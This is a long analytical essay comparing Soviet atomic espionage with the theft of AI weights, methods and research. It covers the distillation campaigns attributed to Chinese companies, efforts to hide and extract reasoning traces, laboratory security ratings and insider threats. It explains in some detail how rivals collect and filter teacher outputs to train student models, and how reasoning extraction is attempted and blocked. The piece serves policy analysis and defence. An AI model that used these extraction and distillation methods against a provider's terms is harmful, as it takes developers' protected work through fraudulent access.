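The first big success came in September 1941, when John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of a secret report in which British physicists concluded that an atomic bomb was possible. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* that Soviet physicists had already done some of the same work. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, close to the British figure of 25 pounds. They relied on a paper that Peierls had published after wondering whether he should. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped their research before they could publish it. The British report added to this work a judgement that a country could build a bomb within a few years.

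The Soviet government did nothing with the report for about a year. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book of that name, quotes a KGB officer who said Beria feared the enemy was trying to trick the country into wasting enormous sums. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, did not see the report until late 1942. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

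In March 1943 the spies supplied two ideas that Soviet physicists had missed, the natural-uranium reactor and the plutonium bomb. The reactor idea led the physicists to the lattice layout almost immediately. According to Ord, the news about plutonium also led them to an American paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. A leading journal had published the paper three years earlier, but they had not noticed it. They could not make plutonium in quantity without a reactor, and they didn't start up their first one until December 1946.

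Reports on implosion reached the Soviets in 1945, the most detailed in September and October. Holloway says that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, also told them that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which rules out using plutonium in the simpler type of bomb. This was new to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to measure. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately supplied the implosion design. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that having the design from two spies reassured the project's leaders that it was not American disinformation. The leaders had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. They copied the design for the bomb they tested in August 1949.

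Few Soviet scientists knew where these ideas came from. Kurchatov presented them as his own suggestions at meetings, and his colleagues then investigated them independently. Other scientists assumed that a second Soviet team was working on the same problem. Kurchatov became famous for his scientific intuition, although some of the ideas credited to it came from stolen documents.

### How much time spying saved

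Three historians have given quite different answers.

| Historian | Estimated gain | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Rhodes | About two years | Soviet physicists learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945 |
| David Holloway | Two or three years, since the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying | Soviet physicists were advanced enough to solve the problems themselves, but more slowly |
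| Michael Gordin | Less uncertainty, but perhaps no time | Soviet scientists rechecked everything the spies sent |

Rhodes's figure mostly measures how much earlier the Soviet Union got one idea. Getting an idea early speeds up a bomb project only if the project would otherwise have had to wait for it, and the Soviet project was still small when the war in Europe ended. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for 400 more people, including support staff. Stalin made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima, so for most of those two years the project could do little with the plutonium idea except research.

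The US government's Smyth Report had described plutonium production by August 1945, so without spies the Soviet Union would still have known about plutonium but not implosion. It would have had to invent implosion or build a uranium bomb, and it had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. This fits Holloway's dates for when the whole project would have finished without spies, although the Soviet Union might have enriched uranium sooner if it had needed it for its first bomb.

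Gordin looks at how Soviet scientists used the stolen documents. If they repeated every calculation and measurement, the theft saved them little work. But a physicist who repeats an experiment knowing the answer doesn't have to try all the alternatives first. Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem. Removing uncertainty probably saved some time too.

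The estimates also depend on whether the design or the fissile material was delaying the bomb, which needed both. Suppose, hypothetically, that the material would have been ready in 1949 and that Soviet physicists would have finished their own design in 1951. A complete design stolen in 1945 would then have brought the bomb forward by only two years, because the material would still not have been ready until 1949. In reality, getting the material did cause long delays. Kurchatov first promised a bomb by 1947, and problems with plutonium production shut the first production reactor for a year. In 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet nuclear programme, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

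Even a two-year gain may have mattered. The Korean War began in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test. On Holloway's dates, the Soviet Union would not have had a bomb by then without its spies.

The Soviet hydrogen bomb program allows a rough comparison between scientists with and without stolen information. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American design. The Soviet leadership set up two groups and showed the intelligence to Zeldovich's group but not to the one that included Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov thought of a different design, which became the first one the Soviet Union tested, in 1953. The American design turned out to be impractical, and both countries abandoned it. Stolen research may be wrong, because a spy can steal only what the other side believes at the time.

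### How stolen knowledge weakened control of uranium

By failing to protect the plutonium route and the implosion design from spies, the United States and Britain also undermined their attempt to withhold good uranium ore by buying up the world's supply. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the Soviet Union's poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, whereas separating enough of the rare isotope for a uranium bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

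Ord's figures complicate this argument. The American uranium bomb took about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, while the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes to make several bombs. The plutonium route therefore did not save uranium, but it avoided isotope separation, which was a larger obstacle for a country recovering from the war.

The Soviet Union still had to find uranium. Its spies reported in February 1945 that the Allies were cornering the market, so Moscow knew it had to look for its own supply. That year Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and the next year prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet occupation zone. American forces had removed 1,000 tons of uranium from the same zone, and American bombers had attacked a plant that made uranium metal. Without the spies, the ore controls would probably still have failed eventually,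 but they might have caused a longer delay. Stolen AI training methods could similarly shorten the delay that chip controls cause.

### What a thief would gain from AI weights and methods

Even with stolen bomb designs and factory plans, the Soviet Union had to build the factories, whereas a thief who steals a model's weights skips the whole training run. To see how much difference this makes, suppose a rival has 5,000 H100 chips and wants a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, or about 94 million chip-hours, to train with published methods. Suppose also that the leading company's secret methods cut the necessary compute by two-thirds for each year it is ahead, and that running one copy of the model takes 40 chips.

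| What the rival steals | Time to train the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 months |
| Methods worth one year of progress | 9 months |
| Methods worth two years of progress | 3 months |
| The weights | None, and it can run 125 copies at once |

The table somewhat overstates the value of methods to a rival because it leaves out the time needed to get them working. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that a description of a method may not be enough, and that even a skilled team might need weeks or months of adjustments.

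Unlike methods, stolen weights usually lose much of their value once the leader releases a better model. Their value also depends on what the thief could get without stealing. A Chinese company can already download a model that trails the best public ones by a few months, so stealing the weights of one of the best would gain it about that much time. This is less than most estimates of what the Soviet Union gained, though a few months matter more in a field this fast. Stealing a stronger, unreleased model would gain it more. Criminals would benefit from weights too, but few of them have the chips or the skill to train a large model, so stolen methods would be almost useless to them.

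Soviet physicists could use what spies gave them because the country had built a strong physics community before the war. Leading Chinese AI companies are in a similar position. They have experienced researchers and publish original methods, so a short description of an American advance might be enough for them to reproduce it.

How much a thief could learn from stolen AI research depends partly on why models improve. According to the scaling hypothesis, developers can build extremely capable AI mainly by making current kinds of models larger. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that if this is right, AI may have no secret comparable to implosion, and a thief would mostly need more chips. But even supporters of the hypothesis say that training a large model takes many small adjustments. Spies who could deliver 10,000 pages about bombs could presumably deliver thousands of pages about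 those adjustments, including how to prepare data and keep many chips working together.

Research judgement is harder to steal. Good researchers have a sense of which problems are worth pursuing, and they acquire it partly by working with other good researchers. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who describes how a doctoral student learns this "taste" from an adviser's reactions to proposed projects. A spy can't put that taste in a document. A country could recruit the researchers themselves, but it might not trust them. The Soviet Union distrusted spies who fled there after working on the Manhattan Project, so it made limited use of them.

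Kurchatov's reputation suggests that a thief can partly make up for lacking the judgement of the people he steals from. Kurchatov knew what the Americans had decided and could recommend the same research without having acquired their judgement. An AI company's records of which experiments worked and which failed would let a rival do much the same, at least until the records ran out. If AI models start choosing the experiments, some of the judgement will be in their weights, and a thief who copied the weights would get it too.

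### Known cases

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was involved with technology companies in China. The documents were more like the plans of a uranium plant than a bomb design, because they could help someone build and run a large computing system, but that person would still have to pay for it.

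In October the FBI announced that it had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive conference room (Leavy, 2026, *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*). A recording of a meeting could contain an idea as compact as the transformer, or a remark that an expensive experiment had failed, though it would not contain a model's weights. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, write that researchers saw the case as a reason for companies to limit more tightly what employees can find out.

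There is probably more theft than the public cases show. British and American intelligence identified Fuchs in 1949, four years after he delivered the implosion design, and only because they had decrypted Soviet messages. A government that stole an AI model would have good reason to use it secretly.

### How far AI companies are from resisting a state

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) complained that American companies gave their AI secrets no better protection than ordinary business software gets. They have since hired many security specialists. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report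 that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Meta keeps its main AI laboratory in a building other employees can't enter. Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities have applied to work there.

RAND researchers have devised a scale to rate how well a company protects its weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that level 1 is enough to stop amateur hackers. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable state agencies, which may have more than 1,000 people for such work. These agencies can spend years on one operation, recruit employees and tamper with equipment before the company receives it.

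In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, a rating that *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to two people familiar with the matter. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably keep out skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at that level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) adds that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers.

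On this evidence, the companies' security is roughly what Hendrycks and his co-authors want against terrorists, or slightly weaker, and far below what Aschenbrenner wants against China. They may not close the gap soon. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* judged that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were on track to protect their weights from states by 2027. It also warned that companies might abandon their security plans because of the cost, as their safety policies allow.

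Rosen wants companies to disconnect important systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. She accepts that this could slow their research. She also wants the government to share classified warnings and expertise. Anne Neuberger, a former senior NSA official, would require companies to do more.

Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, thinks the burden would be smaller than people imagine. He told AI Frontiers that most staff don't need direct access to the full weights, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. That makes level 5 more practical for weights, but it does little to protect training methods, which far more employees have to know. A company could therefore score well on RAND's scale and still lose the algorithmic secrets that Aschenbrenner considers more urgent.

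A model is also harder to protect because a company earns money from it by connecting it to the internet, whereas a government can keep a bomb in a guarded bunker until it decides to use it. Nevo said in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be certain that an attacker could not extract its weights.

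## Whether a company can sell access to a model and keep its secrets

Even if nobody steals a model's weights, its customers learn something from using it, and some of them may work for a rival. They can see that an ability is possible, estimate what it costs to provide, and save the model's answers to train a model of their own.

### What a launch and a price reveal

A successful launch removes doubt about whether an approach is worth funding. The bombing of Hiroshima did this for governments, and OpenAI's reasoning models may have done it for DeepSeek before it released R1. A launch also gives rivals more detail than the bombing did, because anyone can pay to test the model and measure which tasks it does well, how often it fails and how long it takes.

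Rivals can start collecting a new model's answers within a day of its release. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which the Chinese company MiniMax collected answers from Claude to train its own model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

A company's prices reveal something about its costs. Suppose a company charges $10 for a million tokens of output and runs each copy of its model on 40 chips, which rent for $5.60 an hour each. To cover the rent, the 40 chips must produce about 22 million tokens an hour. A rival whose equally good model produces half as much on the same chips can infer that the company has a smaller model or a cheaper way of running one. Price is only a rough guide, though, because the company may be selling at a loss or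 getting its chips for less.

A company could avoid giving any of this away by using a new model only internally. It would then earn nothing directly from the model, and a competitor might reveal the same ability a few months later anyway.

### How distillation works

A rival can learn what to aim for from a company's launches and prices, and can use distillation to help build it. The rival chooses an ability it wants, such as programming, and collects many tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then filters out bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, and trains its own model, called the student, on the rest.

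During training, the student reads a task and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. If it gave a probability *p* to the token that the teacher actually wrote, its error for that token is −log *p*. This is zero if the student was certain of the right token and large if it thought the token unlikely. Software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total:

error = −Σ log *p*(next token, given the task and the answer so far)

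After training on enough examples, the student model tends to write what the teacher model would have written, including on similar tasks that are new to both. Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, and the two models can have quite different designs.

Learning from a teacher model takes fewer attempts because the student doesn't have to search for good answers. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce each solution it can learn from, while a good teacher may supply a complete solution on the first request. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this.

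Distillation is much less useful to someone with few other resources. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and how much training compute the distiller has. Unlike someone who steals a model's weights, a distiller has to build a competent model first and ends up with an imperfect imitation.

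Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection, but American companies complain that rivals secretly distil American models in breach of the terms of use.

### Why companies hide their models' reasoning

Customers typically see only a summary of a reasoning model's written steps. The full steps are especially useful for training other models, because they show how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls them "protected reasoning" and warns that extracting them can help others reproduce the model's abilities.

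Anthropic tested how much hiding a model's reasoning hinders distillation. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent, failing about 44 per cent more tasks. The second student still did well, and without the student's score before any distillation, it is hard to tell whether hiding the reasoning removed most of the benefit or only a little of it.

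OpenAI ran a similar test with programming and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on exact reasoning again did better than those trained on summaries, even after some further reinforcement learning.

### What Anthropic and the US government have reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, according to Just Security.

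Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September, when it attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists the figures for five of them. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
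| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of that growth could reflect better detection. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cautions that such counts are the provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

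Data on this scale costs little compared with training a frontier model. If Alibaba's average exchange produced 5,000 tokens at $10 per million, all 151 million exchanges would have cost about $7.6 million, or roughly 1.5 per cent of the cost of the $520 million training run described earlier. Alibaba would still have had to pay to train its own model.

The US government went further than Anthropic in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy.

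The agencies' evidence on DeepSeek is less clear than that conclusion. They list about a dozen American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and another model, V3. Several of these, including GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original R1, though DeepSeek might have used them for later versions. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek avoided the cost of developing the models that produced that data, but it may have paid very little for the data itself.

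The public response came mainly from the Chinese government. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce addressed the earlier accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had done so and argued that distillation is common in both countries. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that the ministry rejected the September advisory as groundless, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies. The argument that everyone distils does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also has trouble winning public sympathy because it trained its models on huge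 amounts of copyrighted text, which many people pointed out after the February accusations, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### How much of China's progress came from distillation

Counting exchanges doesn't show how much they improved a model. Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that there was strong evidence of distillation, but that it was "far from the only factor" behind Chinese progress. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

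Distillation probably helps much more with some abilities than with others. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that a company without a training process for a particular skill can improve enormously by distilling a little data from the leading model. It adds that most distillation is more routine and consists of using a model to clean up and refine data the company already has.

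Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The American agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said it would be almost impossible to train such a strong model on Fable 5 so quickly, according to SiliconANGLE. Both claims could be right, because Moonshot could have done most of the training before Fable 5 came out and used the distilled data only near the end.

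SCSP also points out that test scores can't show how much of a company's progress came from distilling and how much from its own work. The clearest evidence would come from training two models in the same way, one with the distilled data and one without. Only the Chinese companies could do this for their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

The new American defences may provide a rougher test. If distillation is the core of Chinese development and the defences work, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October with a lag of only 64 days, but that release is too early to count as evidence. Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences took effect, and companies can keep using answers they have already saved.

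This question also affects the case for chip export controls. Anthropic argues that people who see rapid Chinese progress wrongly conclude that the controls have failed, when that progress partly came from distilling American models. It adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it. Both claims may be true, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in them because they support restricting its competitors.

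Distillation also concerns people who worry more about terrorists than about China. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and several of the companies accused of distillation publish their models' weights. A student model won't learn to make a weapon from a teacher model that refuses to explain it, but it can still acquire general skill at programming and research, which helps with attacks as well as honest work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says Zhipu distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models more directly.

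### What nuclear programmes gave away

Bomb makers never had to sell access to the bomb while keeping its secrets, because they had no paying customers for it. But governments published part of what they knew and sold civilian nuclear technology to other countries.

The Smyth Report, the US government's public account of the bomb project, took months to prepare and came out three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how the physicist Henry Smyth sent Oppenheimer a draft of the Los Alamos chapter in February, before anyone had tested a bomb. Officials then cut most of it, removing the engineering of the weapon but keeping the basic nuclear physics. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was readier to publish what outsiders could discover for themselves. He also wanted to leave out metallurgy and much of the chemistry,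 because the average scientist couldn't do that work without materials that were unavailable.

Groves used the report to discourage later leaks. He had Smyth name more people because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit. In his foreword, he threatened severe penalties for anyone who disclosed more.

Despite this care, Soviet readers learned something from the deleted sentence on reactor poisoning. They had only two editions of one book to compare, and they couldn't ask Smyth to explain. An AI company's customers, however, can ask a model millions of questions and base each one on earlier answers. Groves could have every page checked before publication, but a company has to rely mostly on software to check what its model writes.

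Civil nuclear trade is a closer parallel. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States helped other countries build reactors, trained their scientists and declassified much of its reactor research. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium made in that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. Operating the reactor had also taught Indian scientists useful skills, though no one had sold India a bomb design.

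Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, takes natural uranium from its customers and returns it enriched, without ever showing them the centrifuges. This is more like selling access to a model. The centrifuge designs leaked anyway, because Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, copied them in the mid-1970s and took them home, along with lists of suppliers. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

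Khan stole the centrifuge designs through Urenco's supply chain because nobody can work out how to build a centrifuge from Urenco's product, enriched uranium. Better security among its suppliers might therefore have protected Urenco completely. But an AI company with perfect internal security would still give training data to its customers, who can train other models on its model's answers. Unlike reactor fuel, which is used up, those answers can be saved and used to train one model after another.

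Nuclear suppliers also dealt with a limited number of governments, so they could choose their buyers and make sales conditional on inspections. An AI company has too many customers to inspect, and a rival can pose as one of them.

### Defences and what they cost

Anthropic said in October 2026 that its new defences had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by about 90 to 99 per cent (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). According to 许, Anthropic restricts access to reasoning, uses classifiers to block attempts to extract it, and puts tighter limits on accounts that keep trying. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began.

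OpenAI has also reported progress. O'Shei reports that in the company's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

These figures probably overstate how well the companies' defenses work. Anthropic can't count distillers it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI can test only the attacks it has thought of. Distillers can still train on final answers and summaries, which were enough for a fairly good score in Anthropic's experiment.

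Measures that protect a model's secrets can also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic stopped new accounts from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation, and warns on its support site that this may affect software that shortens long conversations or changes a model's tools partway through. Its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, but if one request in 1,000 were an attack and the classifiers caught every one, up to half of the blocked requests would be harmless. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attacks expensive, so a few honest customers pay for requests that were wrongly blocked.

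The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training other models. This could be worse than an open refusal for a customer who is wrongly suspected, because the customer might rely on the altered answer.

Hiding a model's reasoning also makes its mistakes harder to spot. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it when a model works on its own. He admits that the written steps aren't always reliable, but they are often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and a customer who sees them may be able to stop it before it does damage. Outside safety researchers lose the same evidence. Only the company can still read the reasoning, so the public has to trust its account of how the model behaves.

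许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. The company acknowledged that doing nothing is easier, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. It wants other developers to adopt similar measures, since distillers can otherwise switch to a model with weaker protection.

A company could protect its secrets better by selling only to customers it had vetted, or by offering finished products instead of general access. Anthropic already declines to sell Claude in China. But each restriction reduces the income that pays for chips and research, and a company that relies on staying ahead can't give up much of that income.

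## Keeping secrets in a large commercial workforce

Even a company with no customers would have to trust the people who build its models. The Manhattan Project was far bigger than OpenAI or Anthropic, so secrecy may be less hopeless for a company with thousands of staff than it seems to people who picture the project as a small group of physicists in the desert. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but conditions were so bad that many workers soon left. Ord estimates that about 500,000 people worked on it at some point, including perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 scientists.

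Very few Manhattan Project workers knew what they were making. *Life* magazine estimated in 1945 that no more than a few dozen people in the country had understood the whole project, and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms.

### Compartments and penalties

General Groves limited the number of people who understood the purpose of the Manhattan Project by dividing the work into compartments. The women who ran separation machines at Oak Ridge, for example, turned dials to keep a needle in place without knowing that they were enriching uranium. A worker who talked or quit could reveal very little, so the project could stay secret despite high staff turnover.

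Compartmentalizing information also caused problems. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge stored uranium in ways that risked an accidental chain reaction because nobody had explained the danger to them. He also described a team at Los Alamos that took nine months to solve three problems on calculating machines. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell the team what the calculations were for, it solved nine problems in three months.

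Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let scientists at Los Alamos discuss each other's work. This helped them design the bomb, but it also helped Fuchs and Hall, who both worked there, pass secrets to the Soviet Union. AI companies face a similar choice about how widely to share training methods among their staff, because researchers who don't know what their colleagues have tried will repeat failed experiments.

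Manhattan Project workers who revealed secrets faced up to 10 years in prison, and a court could sentence a wartime spy to death. Stealing AI secrets carries similar maximum prison terms, but not the death penalty. According to the Department of Justice, Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, faces up to 10 years for each count of stealing trade secrets and 15 for each count of economic espionage. But no born-secret rule covers AI methods, so a company has to show that it protected a trade secret and that someone improperly took or used it.

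According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the Manhattan Project's security staff kept the project secret from Germany, Japan, Congress and the American public, but not from the Soviet Union. Groves later told Congress that they had concentrated on careless talk rather than disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies, and the two agencies were hostile to each other.

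### Why people spied

Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's workers spied for the Soviet Union, but they were enough to leak important secrets. The same proportion of a company with 5,000 employees would be fewer than five people. Spies did not always need a senior position to be useful. David Greenglass, who supplied information about the explosive parts of the plutonium bomb, was a machinist.

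Most of the spies acted from conviction. Fuchs was a communist who had fled the Nazis. Hall, who was 19 when he offered his services, told the Soviets that theirs was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". Ord reports that Soviet recruiters had more success by appealing to "higher feelings" than by offering money, and that some spies were disgusted when the Soviets tried to pay them. The risk of execution or decades in prison probably deterred people who only wanted to get rich.

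*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that money will probably be a stronger motive for spying in AI than it was in nuclear research, because employees of private companies are more likely to be working for money and to expect lighter punishment. Twitter provides a precedent. Ahmad Abouammo, a manager there, took bribes to give Saudi officials private information about users (Straight Arrow News, *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had brought one of the charges against him, over a false invoice, in the wrong place (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026).

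The motive in the OpenAI bugging case is less clear. Prosecutors allege that the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets to Saudi Arabia for the engineer's wife and infant son (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026)). The FBI arrested the engineer days before he was due to follow them on a one-way ticket, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026).

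Conviction could still motivate AI spies. Some may be nationalists, as Khan was when he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and others may believe that all software should be open. In 1995 Hall defended his spying as a way to prevent one country from having a monopoly on the bomb. That reasoning could also appeal to people who aren't communists, and an AI researcher might likewise want to prevent a monopoly on superintelligence.

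### A workforce that changes jobs

Leading AI companies have grown too fast for most employees to know each other well. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* puts its headcount at roughly 5,000 in June 2026. If both figures are right, more than nine in ten of its employees had worked there for less than three years. But most of them don't need to know how to train a frontier model. Scher and his co-authors think only a few hundred people across the top companies are essential.

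Many of the researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

Researchers also often move between competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire found that OpenAI had lost about a third of its new hires within two years, and that its engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

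Researchers in California can usually leave an AI company and start work at a rival right away, because the state has banned most non-compete clauses since 1872. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some staff to clauses lasting up to a year. That would be long enough for many AI secrets to lose their value, since competitors are often only months behind. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson has argued that California's ban helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, because ideas spread quickly between companies. If he is right, a law that stopped researchers from moving to rivals would protect existing secrets but slow new discoveries.

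Companies can still sue over stolen trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get xAI's secrets. Prosecutors can also bring charges, as they did in February 2026 against two former Google engineers and one engineer's husband over designs for a phone processor (Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026)).

These cases are much easier to prove when someone has copied files. Security software can flag an employee who suddenly downloads thousands of documents, but it can't detect what a person remembers. A researcher who avoids an experiment because she saw it fail at her last company may not think of this as using a secret. Some American courts will stop people from taking a job in which they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets, but California's courts have refused to do so. Each person who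 leaves with a secret therefore adds to the number of people who could leak it, which is *m* in the lead-time formula.

### Clearances for AI staff

AI companies already watch their employees more closely than most businesses do. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, Constantin reports. It also dismissed three researchers after an investigation into leaks, according to 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). According to the same article, security officers recommend checking employees' finances and social lives and giving them lie-detector tests.

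A government clearance would go further, because investigators could check official records for false identities, debts and foreign ties, and staff would have to report suspicious approaches from foreigners. This would help against applicants with false identities and governments that pressure people after they are hired, two dangers that Anthropic described to investors.

But clearances don't reliably identify spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. British officials cleared Fuchs despite reports that he was a communist. Oppenheimer had communist friends and relatives, and army security officers wanted to keep him out, but Groves overruled them. A strict rule against communist ties would have excluded both Fuchs, the project's most damaging spy, and Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos.

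Security clearances normally go only to citizens. A citizenship rule would have kept out Ding, who is Chinese, and the Saudi engineer charged in the Twitter case, but not Abouammo, who is American. It would also have kept out many honest researchers, the loss of talent that Hendrycks and his co-authors warned about. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that vetting could weaken the most careful companies if the people they reject go to work for less careful ones.

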